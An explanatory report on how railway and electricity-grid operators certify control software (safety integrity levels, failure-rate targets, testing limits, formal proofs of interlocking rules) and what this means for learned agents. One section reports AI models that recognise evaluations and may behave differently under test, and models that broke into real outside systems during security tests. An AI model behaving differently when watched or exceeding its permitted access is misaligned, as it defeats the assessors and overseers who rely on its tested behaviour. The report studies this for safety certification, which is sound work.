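# How Grid and Rail Operators Certified Automated Control Software, and What Carries Over to Learned Agents

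## What the control software does and who approves it

Railways and electricity grids use software to control dangerous equipment continuously. Signalling engineers began moving the safety logic of railways into computers in the 1980s. Electricity companies have run their transmission networks from central control rooms since the 1950s, and added more computing after a blackout hit the northeastern United States in 1965. To decide whether a program is fit for the job, the rail industry mostly examines the product, while the electricity industry mostly examines the organisation that runs the software and the people who use it. A railway signalling computer, for example, enters service once somebody outside the development team has judged the evidence for its safety.

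Both methods developed around programs whose rules engineers had written. Developers now propose using machine-learned systems, whose rules nobody writes, in the same control rooms.

### From the track to the timetable

Rail control starts with locating the trains. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) describes two devices that do this. A track circuit sends a current through the rails of one section of line to a detector at the far end. When a train enters, its axles connect the two rails, the current no longer reaches the detector, and the section is reported as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect, so most faults make an empty section appear occupied. Rust and dirt, however, can insulate the wheels from the rails and hide a real train, so most railways require a minimum amount of traffic over each circuit, typically one train a day. The other device, an axle counter, counts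 the axles entering and leaving a section and reports it clear only if the numbers match.

This information goes to the interlocking, the system that stops conflicting train movements. The interlocking clears a signal only when every section ahead is unoccupied, conflicting routes are locked out, and nothing can roll in from a side track. The points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) must also be in the right position and stay locked there for as long as the train may run over them.

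Engineers often write these conditions into a table with one row for each route. Pachl's example, a small junction where a single line leaves a double one, has twelve routes over five sets of points. The row for one route locks out seven others and fixes the position of four sets of points. Programmers can turn such a table directly into software. For big stations the tables become unwieldy, so many interlockings instead use a standard block of logic for each piece of track, with the blocks connected in the same pattern as the track. In both designs a signal engineer can look up why the system refused a route.

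Train protection brakes a train if its driver misses a signal. It sends equipment on board the speed limits and how far the train may travel, and the brakes are applied if the train exceeds either. Britain's main lines use a fairly basic version, fitted at the riskier signals and junctions. The Office of Rail and Road's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) estimates that it removed about 85% of the risk from trains running past stop signals. The regulator counts no main-line deaths from that cause since the 1999 regulations that required the equipment. The European Train Control System, which is gradually replacing it, supervises speed throughout the journey. This requires a figure for how well the train brakes, and if someone enters one that overstates the braking, the system can no longer guarantee where the train will stop.

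The software that decides where trains should go sits above all this. A signaller, or an automatic route-setting program, requests routes from the interlocking one after another. Traffic management software works further ahead, predicting where trains will get in each other's way and calculating changes to the plan.

### Vital and non-vital software

Railway engineers classify software in this chain as vital if its failure could directly cause an accident, and non-vital otherwise. Interlocking and train protection are vital, while route setting and traffic management normally are not, because they can only send requests to the interlocking. If a traffic management program requests two routes that would bring trains together, the interlocking rejects one of them, which delays passengers but prevents a collision.

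The arrangement depends on a working interlocking. When the interlocking has failed and staff have to verbally authorize a train to pass a stop signal without the route locked, Pachl's procedure requires them to switch off automatic point setting first. Otherwise the program could move the points in the train's path. So "non-vital" describes a program's place in a working system, and the same code can become dangerous when the interlocking fails.

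American law draws a version of this line. The federal rules for computer-based signalling, in the eCFR, exempt existing types of central dispatching system, except where part of such a system performs safety-critical functions within a new train control system or affects its safety. The European distinction is less sharp. According to AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide by a company that sells programming tools, the European standard for railway software covers centralised traffic control as well as interlockings. Its lowest grade, "Basic Integrity", is for software that is not safety-related. Above that are four safety integrity levels, which set how strict development and checking must be. A European traffic management program therefore still has to meet some requirements, though lighter ones.

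### From the substation to the generator

Grid operators use an energy management system, control-room software that monitors a transmission network and helps to run it. Giri's *Real-Time Grid Management* describes the system's parts and how often each one runs. Every two to four seconds, the system collects voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers from substations. These measurements carry no time stamps, arrive with varying delays and contain errors of unknown size.

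Every 10 to 30 seconds, the state estimator cleans up the grid measurements by fitting them to a mathematical model of the network. This produces a best estimate of conditions everywhere, including at substations that send no data. Contingency analysis then uses the estimate to calculate, separately for each of many possible failures, how power would flow afterwards. Control rooms use these results to check N-1 security, the rule that the grid must stay within limits after losing any single line, transformer or generator. If a result shows that the grid would exceed those limits, the operators decide whether to act at once.

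Dispatch decides how much each power plant should produce to keep costs as low as the network's limits allow. Automatic generation control uses the results to adjust generators every 4 to 10 seconds and hold the grid's frequency steady. The energy management system's other applications mostly give information to people. Giri calls automatic generation control the system's only closed-loop application, meaning the only one that sends its output directly to equipment and receives the effects directly as input.

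Two kinds of automation work alongside the control room and act without operator approval. Protection relays, which utilities have installed by the millions, disconnect a piece of equipment as soon as they detect a fault. Remedial action schemes handle problems that extend beyond one piece of equipment. Engineers decide in advance which generators, loads or lines a scheme will trip under a given grid condition, and the scheme trips them when that condition occurs.

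The grid's control chain has no close counterpart to the railway interlocking. A relay disconnects equipment once the current is already flowing; it does not screen dispatch instructions beforehand. An error in the state estimate can also pass through the contingency analysis and reach the operator's screen with no sign that it is wrong. It is therefore hard to sort grid software into vital and non-vital, because a program that only advises operators can still do a lot of damage if they have no other view of the network.

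### Why a train can stop and a grid cannot

In engineering, a safe state is a condition that a system can fall back to without danger. A train's safe state is standing still, so designers make signals go to stop whenever equipment fails. The American rules define a "most restrictive state" for electronic devices, equivalent to a track circuit's relay with the current off.

Stopping trains is only a temporary solution, because passengers cannot sit in a tunnel indefinitely. Railways get traffic moving again through degraded working, which means fallback procedures with few engineering safeguards. The Office of Rail and Road regards these procedures as inherently less reliable. Not every failure leads to a stop, either. A wrong-side failure leaves the railway in an unsafe condition, for example by showing a clear signal when it should show stop. The regulator cites the December 1988 crash at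 Clapham Junction in London as an example. Such failures are rare, but the regulator now counts them among the main signalling risks that remain.

A grid has no safe state to fall back to. Generation has to follow demand second by second, so if a control system froze every generator at its current output, the frequency would drift as soon as demand changed. Switching everything off would cause the blackout the software exists to prevent. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line, but its power moves at once to other lines, which may then overload.

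A check on an automatic railway controller can block an action and leave the train where it is. Blocking an action on a grid also affects what happens next and may be the wrong choice, so this difference is important when designing a check.

### Verification, validation, certification, authorisation

People outside engineering use these four words more or less interchangeably. They answer different questions.

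Verification means checking whether the developers built the product correctly, by comparing each stage of the work with the requirements set for it. Validation means checking whether they built the correct product, one that does what its users need in the place where they will use it. The American rules define the two terms in almost those words. Suppose the specification for a level crossing requires the barriers to come down 20 seconds before a train arrives. Software that meets this requirement would pass verification, but it could still fail validation if 20 seconds is too short for a tractor with a trailer to clear the crossing.

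Certification is a formal statement that a product, company or person meets stated requirements. Much of the difference between rail and grid lies in which of these is certified. Authorisation is permission from a public authority to put equipment into use. A certificate can support an application for authorisation, but it does not grant that permission. Official findings can also be narrow. Under 49 CFR 236.1003, the American "Type Approval" for train protection records only the regulator's agreement that a system *could* fulfil the requirements.

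### Who approves railway software

The railway or its supplier must first write a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor then judges the software under the European standard, in a role separate from those of the verifier and the validator. The last step is approval by the safety authority. In Britain this is the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which authorises equipment into service and can use enforcement powers if it finds the software inadequate. A newer edition of ORR's *Command, control and signalling* asks railways to involve the regulator while the design can still change. The railway remains responsible for managing the risk throughout.

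In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration itself decides whether the safety case succeeds. Under the eCFR, the railroad must show "with a high degree of confidence" that the product will not raise risk above its previous level. New kinds of train control need the agency's approval. For most other products, the railroad only has to file information at least 180 days before use, but the agency can turn the filing into a full application for good cause. The listed causes include reliance on safety concepts outside accepted practice, which would very probably apply to a learned controller.

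### Who approves grid software

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the central body in North America. It sets reliability standards that bind the organisations running the transmission grid, and it certifies the operators in their control rooms. No authority tests dispatch software and certifies it for general use across grids.

Australia once had something closer to product approval, at least on paper. Its electricity rules required the market operator to get authorisation for every change to the software that runs the national market. In 1999 the body then in charge began to treat changes as approved if the operator followed its own change procedure and fewer than six market participants objected. The Australian Energy Regulator inherited the duty in 2005. By 2012 it had taken no active part for several years, and that year it asked for the duty to be removed.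 The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules, agreed in a draft decision, *National Electricity Amendment (AER Authorisation of Software Changes by AEMO) Rule 2014* (2014), noting that the regulator had no expertise in the software. An annual audit and duties to document the dispatch process would remain.

Western Australia, which runs a separate market, is a partial exception. AEMO's *Compliance and audit* records that the market operator of the time had its software certified before new balancing markets opened in July 2012. The certificate covered compliance with the market rules in force on that date. Later audits had a similar scope. The consultancy RBP set out to check whether the software matched its mathematical formulation and the rules, and whether the operator could reproduce past results. These checks are useful, but a program can follow the market rules exactly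 and still use a faulty model of the network. *Report to Minister for Energy on AEMO compliance 2024-25*, from the state's economic regulator, ERA, notes that the year's compliance work did not include validating or certifying the dispatch engine.

### Three kinds of learned system

"Machine learning" covers systems that would enter these chains at quite different places.

A perception model turns raw sensor data into a description of the world. For example, a camera system on the front of a train might report whether a person is on the track. The system doesn't choose what the train does, but whatever brakes the train acts on its report.

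A reinforcement-learning policy is a program that chooses actions. Developers train it by having it try actions in a simulator, scoring the results, and adjusting it towards higher scores. On a grid, the policy might learn which circuit breakers to open or close to relieve an overloaded line.

A language-model agent works through text and other software. In *Digital Twin + AI*, Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) sketch a virtual assistant for the grid control room that would draw on reliability standards and operators' notes, test options on a simulated copy of the grid, and recommend what to do. They specify that the final decision belongs to the operator, "Not AI". This keeps the existing approval system intact, because a person still holds the certificate. How much protection it provides depends on whether the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree.

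The last two are learned agents, which choose or propose control actions using a policy acquired in training. All three kinds are opaque, meaning nobody can check their behaviour by reading their rules, but the difficulty differs between them.

The perception model cannot be compared with a complete specification, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a person on the track looks like in rain at dusk. The model's own criterion for recognizing a person is spread across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted.

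Engineers know which measurements go into the reinforcement-learning policy, which actions can come out and what the scoring rule rewarded. But they cannot see how the policy turns measurements into actions, and they cannot use the scoring rule to predict what it will do in a situation that the simulator never produced.

A language-model agent's explanation of its recommendation is more output, and it need not match the process that led to the recommendation. The agent can still seem the least opaque of the three because it explains itself at any length in good English. The vendor may also keep the parameters secret or replace the model with a new version. Control rooms already run millions of lines of suppliers' secret code, but an inspector given that code could read the rules in it, whereas a language model's parameters contain no rules an inspector could read.

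Rail and grid operators learned to trust control software with written rules that someone other than the author could check. Which of their practices still justify trusting a learned agent, and which worked only because people could read the rules?

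## Failure-rate targets and the limits of testing

Before rail engineers design a safety function, they usually settle how often it may fail dangerously. European law offers two figures, once in a billion operating hours if a failure could kill many people and once in ten million hours if it could kill a few. No developer can show by testing alone that a program meets the stricter figure, because the tests would take hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers therefore rely mostly on evidence about how the software was developed, and machine learning supplies much less of that evidence.

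### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs how railways assess the risks of a change, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022), an association of railway companies, defines the central hazard of the European Train Control System (ETCS) as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". This wording limits the hazard to what the equipment does with the information it receives, so engineers have to control wrong inputs, such as an overstated braking figure, separately.

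The next step is to set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which the railway will accept the hazard. For this system, national safety authorities agree an overall rate, and UNISIG, a consortium of signalling suppliers, derives the equipment requirements from it (UNISIG, 2022). UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) lists the mandatory requirements.

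Where no such figure exists, the company proposing the change can choose among three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable. It can follow a code of practice, meaning written rules that cover the hazard and are widely recognised in the rail industry. It can compare the new system with an existing one that has proved safe in use and does a similar job in similar conditions. Or it can estimate the risk explicitly, in words or in numbers. The independent assessor may not dictate the choice.

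The two legal targets apply under explicit estimation. The stricter one, 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, is for functions whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, which the European Commission defines as one that typically affects many people and kills several. The other, 10⁻⁷, is for functions whose failure could directly cause a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one. "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail first. If another safeguard could still prevent the accident, the company can argue for a looser target. The central hazard of the European Train Control System is that a train runs past its safe distance. The stricter target would apply because that train could hit another full of passengers.

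*Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017), written for the EU's rail agency, explains that only wrong-side failures count against these targets. A fault that only stops the train causes delays but does not count. A grid has no safe state, so a comparable target for a grid controller would have to count many more kinds of failure. The N-1 security criterion sets no hourly failure rate for the software.

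France also requires that a change not lower the overall safety of the railway, a principle called *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"). EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note by the French rail safety authority, describes this as the very minimum. EU law allows a target looser than 10⁻⁹ if the company can show that the change would maintain the country's existing level of safety, and the French principle then sets the minimum. When a company estimates its risks explicitly, it must keep each hazard below a threshold that depends on how severe the accident could be, even if the change improves safety elsewhere.

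### Why software gets a grade instead of a rate

Jovicic points out that companies demonstrate the 10⁻⁹ target only for random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. Engineers have records of how often components fail, so they can calculate how often a combination of failures would defeat the design. Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, so the same combination of inputs and conditions produces the same failure every time, on every train that runs the program. The European standards treat software integrity as impossible to quantify.

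Operators use safety integrity levels (SILs) instead of measured failure rates for software. According to Jovicic, a function with a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour calls for SIL 4, and one with 10⁻⁷ calls for SIL 2. The level determines which methods developers must use. "SIL 4 software" is therefore software developed by the strictest listed methods, and nobody has shown by measurement that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

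CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the current European software standard, better known as EN 50716, lists the techniques and rates each one "mandatory", "highly recommended", "recommended" or "not recommended", or makes no recommendation either way. Levels 1 and 2 share one set of ratings, and levels 3 and 4 share another. To check a component at SIL 4, for example, developers run it on chosen test cases and measure how much of the code those tests reached. They also either analyse the code without running it or prove its properties mathematically, a method the next section covers. If developers choose an approved combination of techniques, the software assessor must accept it and checks only that they applied it correctly.

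For the central hazard of a train protection system, the safety case would contain the tolerable rate, the calculation for the hardware, the records of how the software was developed, and the conditions on which the argument depends, such as correct braking figures. The company must keep a hazard record naming who controls each hazard, and it must hand over to the railway any condition it cannot control.

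An independent assessor then studies the change, examines the company's processes for safety and quality, and checks that staff followed them. The assessor must report any breaches it found and the limits of its work. It can be an outside body or part of the company, as long as it is independent and competent. EN 50716 has a separate software assessor, who covers only the program. The company uses the independent assessor's report to decide whether to accept the change, and applies for any authorisation it needs.

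Most of the evidence about the software is indirect. Careful methods very probably leave fewer faults, but the standard has no formula for converting a list of methods into a failure rate. CENELEC acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove that a reasonably complex safety program has no faults, especially in its specification and design.

### How long a test would have to run

Running software and counting its failures cannot establish that it meets the strictest failure-rate targets. Two papers from 1993 showed why: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

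Suppose a program fails dangerously at a steady rate of p per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is then e^(−pn). A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a rate as high as p with confidence C, say 95%. This requires a test so long that a program with rate p would survive it at most 5% of the time. In other words, e^(−pn) must be no greater than 1 − C, which gives

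n = −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, the numerator is almost exactly 3, so a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit, running day and night | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ (for comparison) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |

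After a single failure, the tester would need about 4.7 billion hours in total to support the same claim about 10⁻⁹. In practice the developers would fix the fault, which changes the program and restarts the count of test hours.

Some railways operate a thousand trains, but even a fleet that size would have to run the software for more than three years to produce the evidence needed to approve it at 10⁻⁷. That record would come too late to support approval, though a railway should still use it to check the claim afterward.

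Littlewood and Strigini also argued that a tester who has seen a program run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should expect an even chance of it surviving another t hours. A year without failure therefore justifies only modest confidence in the following year, and almost none in the next hundred thousand years. To claim more, the tester needs strong evidence beyond the test results. They considered several possible sources, including the quality of the development process, and concluded that none could justify claiming a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

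The formula also makes testing look easier than it is, because it assumes a steady failure rate. A conventional program fails when certain inputs trigger a fault, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur. The rate can change if a railway moves the unchanged program to a line with a different layout. The test therefore has to present situations in the same proportions as real service, including the very rare ones. Testers must also notice every failure, but an error may go unreported if, for example, a train overruns its limit on an empty line without hitting anything.

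Simulation can supply the hours. A thousand computers, each simulating a train at a thousand times normal speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But a failure-free result would apply only to the simulated railway. To apply it to the real one, someone would have to show that the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as they really occur, including those that arise once in a billion hours, and gathering that evidence is about as hard as the original test.

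### How the European standard rates machine learning

If testing cannot show that a system meets the target, approval depends on how the software was developed, and a learned system has to fit into the standard's tables of development methods. EN 50716 has replaced EN 50128, the older standard for signalling software. CENELEC requires conflicting national standards to be withdrawn by 30 October 2026. The Slovak edition of EN 50716, for example, cancels the national version of EN 50128 from that date.

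The table for software architecture contains a line for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Its ratings look like this beside those of some conventional techniques:

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined interfaces | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Defensive programming (the program checks its own data for anomalies) | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
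| Fault detection and diagnosis | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Developers may use a "not recommended" technique if they record their reasons, and the assessor may accept them. None of the approved combinations of techniques includes machine learning, so developers who use it have to justify that choice themselves. At Basic Integrity, the grade for software that is not safety-related, the standard makes no recommendation for or against machine learning. A learned program that only proposes timetable changes to a working interlocking could well belong in this grade.

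CENELEC sets out the difficulties with machine learning in an annex. In conventional development, engineers break requirements down until each piece of code has its own requirement to satisfy, and they check every stage. Training does not produce pieces that can be matched to requirements in this way. Testers can tell which branches of an ordinary program their tests have reached, but they have no equivalent measure for a trained model and cannot make up for it by analysing the code. The training data may also leave out situations that occur in service. People choose machine learning because it can handle cases that nobody specified, but in those cases the validator has nothing to compare the result against. Small changes to a picture can also completely change what a model recognises in it. CENELEC is not yet confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve these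 problems.

Developers can still follow the conventional rules when they write the training program and the software that runs the model. Doing so gives good grounds for believing that the computer calculates correctly with the learned parameters, but none for believing that the parameters themselves are right.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, find the same difficulty in the safety case as a whole. They argue that classical safety cases depend on precise specifications, identifiable hazards and components that respond consistently to the same inputs. Developers of large AI models discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues propose that safety cases for such models should rely more on statistics and comparison with existing systems, and that developers should keep updating them. That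 may be the best available approach, but it relies more on testing, which provides the weakest evidence for the strictest targets.

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to *Railway Applications* that would leave the ratings as they are. In the table's machine-learning line, only a cross-reference would change. The draft specifies that the table applies to software that runs on the railway, and not directly to the tools that developers use. The "not recommended" rating would therefore not apply to using a language model to draft test cases for a SIL 4 program, although the standard's separate requirements for tools would. CENELEC says it is cautious because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage. Comments were due by 26 June 2026.

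All this narrows the choices under the EU regulation. A code of practice has to be widely recognised, or at least acceptable to the assessor, and CENELEC reports that no generally recognised good practice has emerged for verifying machine learning. A comparison needs a similar system with a good record, which the first learned controller of its kind will not have. The remaining option is explicit risk estimation, for which a company may have to quantify the risk.

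### What the French authority would require

EPSF addressed this problem in a note in October 2023. The authority admitted that it had no expertise in machine learning and offered the note as a starting point for discussion. The note distinguishes between models that take part directly in a safety action, with no person routinely checking the output, and models that give information to a person who decides.

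EPSF divides the models that act into perception models and decision models. A perception model might read a trackside signal and pass the result to a conventional program, which decides whether to brake. A decision model would choose the safety action itself. EPSF set requirements only for perception models and for models that advise people, and left decision models for later study because they raise issues of their own. A learned agent that acts on its own is a decision model, so the note sets no requirements for it.

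EPSF wants the company to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output of a perception model, within a stated scope of use. An output is accurate if it is correct and arrives in time. The company must also be able to state a maximum probability for every wrong output that could lead to a hazard.

EPSF uses an imaginary obstacle detector to explain why it asks for a separate figure for each output. The detector sorts camera images into six classes: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train carries on if the detector finds no obstacle and makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock. For smoke, the train speeds up to the permitted maximum, because stopping beside a fire could set it alight. Mistaking a tree for a rock makes no difference, since the train brakes for both, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train accelerate towards the person.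 An average accuracy over all six classes would hide this difference, so the safety case needs separate figures for "no obstacle" and "smoke".

The note traces a model's errors to several causes. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary between, say, clear signals and all others. The training data may not cover every situation on the line, or training may not find the best available solution. Nobody knows exactly where the true boundary lies, so testers can only estimate how far the model is from it. Even a good estimate can become outdated, for instance when the railway installs a new design of signal gantry.

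For advisory models, EPSF instead expects the person using the output to understand it well enough to question it, and to have some other way of checking it. But if a system for finding cracked rails misses a crack, the maintenance engineer receives no warning to question. Keeping a person in charge therefore protects much better against false alarms than against missed defects.

In the note, EPSF asks how many tests a company would need for the results to be statistically significant against the safety objective. This is the central statistical question, and EPSF gives no figure.

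### From accuracy per picture to failures per hour

Developers of perception models usually report the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly, while the safety target is a number of dangerous failures per hour. Because the units differ, even a very good accuracy figure is not enough to answer EPSF's question.

Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour. A model that is right 99.9% of the time will get 36 of them wrong every hour. Many of those errors would be harmless. If the model misses a person in one picture and finds them in the next, the brakes come on a tenth of a second late, so counting all 36 errors as dangerous exaggerates the risk. But errors tend to cluster. Someone in dark clothes in front of a dark wall looks much the same in fifty pictures in a row, and a model that misses them in the first may well miss them in all fifty. Treating those errors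 as independent would underestimate the risk.

It makes more sense to count encounters. For missed obstacles, the rate of dangerous failures is roughly the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the chance that the system fails to detect the obstacle in time. If a train meets a person on the track once every 1,000 hours (an invented figure), the system can miss at most one person in 10,000 and still meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the formula above, a company would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Staging or collecting that many encounters would be expensive, but a determined company could do it. For obstacles that could derail a full train, the target would be 10⁻⁹ per hour, and at the same rate of encounters the company would need 3 million.

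The encounters have to be different from one another, since a million pictures of 500 encounters count as roughly 500 tests. The failure rate also depends on the line. A model with the same accuracy would fail more often on an unfenced rural track than on a fenced high-speed one, because people get onto the rural track more often. False reports of smoke need a separate calculation, since the model could produce one at any time.

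Failures are harder to count for a learned agent that controls a grid, because its decisions do not come as separate encounters. An agent that makes one decision every five minutes and gets 99.99% of them right will make a bad one about once every 35 days. Depending on the state of the network, that decision might have no effect or overload a line. And since each action changes the power flows the agent must respond to next, a series of reasonable-looking actions could leave the network unable to withstand the loss of one more line. Scoring individual decisions would miss this, so testers would have to run long sequences and count how often the network ends up outside its limits.

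### Behaviour under test and in service

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in service as it did under test. Engineers rarely had to state this assumption for an interlocking, which responds to the same inputs the same way whether or not it is being tested. Conventional software can break the assumption. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. But someone had written that rule into the code, where researchers later found it.

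Nobody needs to write such a rule into a language model. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it may not, and an assessor cannot rule out such behaviour by reading the model's parameters.

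Anthropic described the opposite mistake in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described the environment as simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. A control-room agent that made this mistake might take risks with a live network that are acceptable only in a training exercise.

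A reinforcement-learning policy whose only inputs are voltages and power flows is much less likely to have a concept of a test. It can still behave differently in service than in testing, just because a simulator's measurements are cleaner or arrive more regularly than a real grid's.

If an agent acts differently when it detects a test, even 3 billion hours of testing without a failure would establish only how often it fails under test. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by feeding the agent recorded data from a real control room, but a recording does not respond to what the agent does. If the agent opens a circuit breaker, the recorded power flows carry on unchanged. The data then no longer match a real grid, and a capable agent could notice.

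## Proving interlocking rules correct

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every situation a program could face, as long as the program's rules are available to reason about. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) notes that the current European software standard highly recommends such "formal methods" at all four safety integrity levels. For the lower two levels, the previous standard merely recommended them.

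### How engineers write the rules

The rules of an interlocking begin as signalling principles, general requirements such as "points must not move while a train is on them". Engineers apply these principles to a particular station using a scheme plan, a drawing of its tracks, points and signals. They then write the site data, which set the conditions for every route, signal and set of points there.

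Most computer-based interlockings on Britain's main lines are Solid State Interlockings, which British Rail and two suppliers developed in the 1980s. Every installation runs the same core program, which was only about 20 kilobytes long when Morley described it in *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (1996). At least once a second, the program reads the positions of trains, points and signals, consults the site data and sends out commands.

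One of Morley's examples is a rule for a route over two sets of points. Before locking the route, the program must check that each set of points is in the required position or free to move there, and that no conflicting route has claimed the track. It then locks the route, commands the points and reserves each stretch of track on it. Other rules release those stretches one at a time behind the train.

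Engineers can validate the core program once and reuse it everywhere, but the site data are new at each station. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022) treat the data as a program in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* because the data resemble one. Checkers traditionally read the data line by line and run many tests. Morley calls the reading "extremely arduous" and notes that nobody can simulate every combination. Even the control tables that specify the data are so hard to get right that some railways have stopped using them for this purpose.

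### A junction small enough to prove by hand

Suppose a main line and a branch line merge into one track at a single set of points. The main route needs the points in their normal position, and the branch route needs them reversed. Both routes cross the same section of track, called J here. Only four things can happen:

| Step | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lock main route | Neither route is locked | Points go to normal; main route becomes locked |
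| Lock branch route | Neither route is locked | Points go to reverse; branch route becomes locked |
| Train enters J | A route is locked and J is empty | J becomes occupied |
| Train leaves J | J is occupied | J becomes empty; the locked route is released |

An invariant is a statement that is true when the system starts and remains true after every step. This junction needs three:

- The two routes are never locked at the same time.
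- If a route is locked, the points are in the position it needs.
- If J is occupied, a route is locked.

At the start, J is empty and neither route is locked, so all three invariants hold. The proof then shows, for each step, that if the invariants hold before it, they still hold after it.

The step "lock main route" is allowed only when the branch route is unlocked, and it does not change the branch route, so the two cannot both be locked afterwards. The step also sets the points to normal, as the main route requires. Since a route is now locked, the statement about J is true whether or not a train is there. The same reasoning applies to locking the branch route.

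A train can enter J only when a route is locked, and its entry changes no route or set of points. When the train leaves, J is empty and neither route is locked, as at the start. Therefore, no allowed step can break an invariant, and by induction, no sequence of allowed steps can either.

The points therefore never move under a train, because they move only when neither route is locked, and the last invariant guarantees that J is then empty. If a programmer forgot to check the main route before locking the branch, the proof would fail at that step. The engineer would see which rule was wrong and how both routes came to be locked.

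This proof takes 12 small checks (three invariants times four steps), only slightly fewer than the junction's 16 possible states. The saving grows with the number of junctions. Ten separate junctions of this kind have about a trillion possible combined states but only 40 steps, so 120 checks are enough if each invariant is worded to cover every junction.

### Half a million small proofs

SafeCap, a tool developed by Iliasov and colleagues, applies this method to real Solid State Interlockings. Engineers first turn the scheme plan into a mathematical model, partly by hand. SafeCap then works through the site data and lists every way the data can change the interlocking's state. Its developers have written 55 signalling principles as invariants. For each invariant and each state update, SafeCap tries to prove that the invariant still holds after the update.

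Iliasov and colleagues estimate that a typical task takes about 500,000 small proofs, one for each pairing of 50 invariants with 10,000 updates. The interlocking could have around 2^2000 states, a number with more than 600 digits, so no computer could check them one by one. In the largest of three recent projects, with 190 routes and more than 112,000 updates, the run took 265 seconds on a 16-core PC. The smallest took three seconds. Setting up the tool and writing a commentary on the results brought the total to a couple of days, according to *SafeCap*, a page by SYSTRA, the engineering company that helped develop the tool.

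By 2022 the team had checked 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 for live commercial projects. In the trials, SafeCap found errors that the team had planted and others that were already known. SYSTRA says SafeCap also found errors that nobody running the trials had known about, including some that would have let points move under trains. Those data were not in service.

Not everything that SafeCap reports is a mistake. Iliasov and colleagues sort its findings into four kinds:

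- Errors, which the engineers have to correct.
- Vulnerabilities, where the dangerous combination cannot occur at present, but only because of some other rule. Somebody who later edits that other rule could make it possible without realising.
- Intentional violations, where the railway breaks a principle on purpose, for instance to let one train couple to another.
- False positives, where the site data do comply but the tool cannot show it.

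The junction above shows how a vulnerability can arise. Its locking rules never check whether J is empty. They rely on a train in J always having a locked route. A change to the rule for releasing routes could remove that protection. Old interlockings contain many such shortcuts because processing power was once scarce. Iliasov and colleagues give no count for each kind of finding, so it is unclear how many real errors the live projects contained.

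In 2022 SafeCap was an advisory tool. An industry group led by Network Rail, which runs Britain's main lines, had approved it for use, but engineers still did all their manual checks and tests. The developers were writing a safety case for replacing some of these in stages, so that engineers would come to depend on the tool gradually. The worst outcome they considered was that SafeCap would miss a serious error and nobody would look for it.

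In *The SafeCap trajectory*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe changes they had to make after the approval, once they had tried the tool on many commercial projects. By late 2025 they had used it on a "substantial number" of live projects, according to *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). They still describe its scope as only part of verifying the site data, which is itself only part of verifying a signalling system, so other checks are still needed.

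James, Moller and Roggenbach describe how Swansea University transferred technology similar to SafeCap to the supplier Siemens Mobility between 2007 and 2022. A more ambitious approach is to prove a general set of interlocking rules correct once, for every station that could use them. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) reports a first attempt on a simplified case.

### From specification to code on the Paris metro

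SafeCap checks rules that engineers have already written. With the B method, which dates from the late 1980s, developers prove the software correct as they write it. The best-known example is Météor, the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998.

The developers first write an abstract model of what the program must do. For example, the program might have to find the nearest obstacle ahead of a train, but the model doesn't specify how. They then write a more detailed version, called a refinement, which could be a loop that goes through a list of obstacles and keeps the shortest distance found so far.

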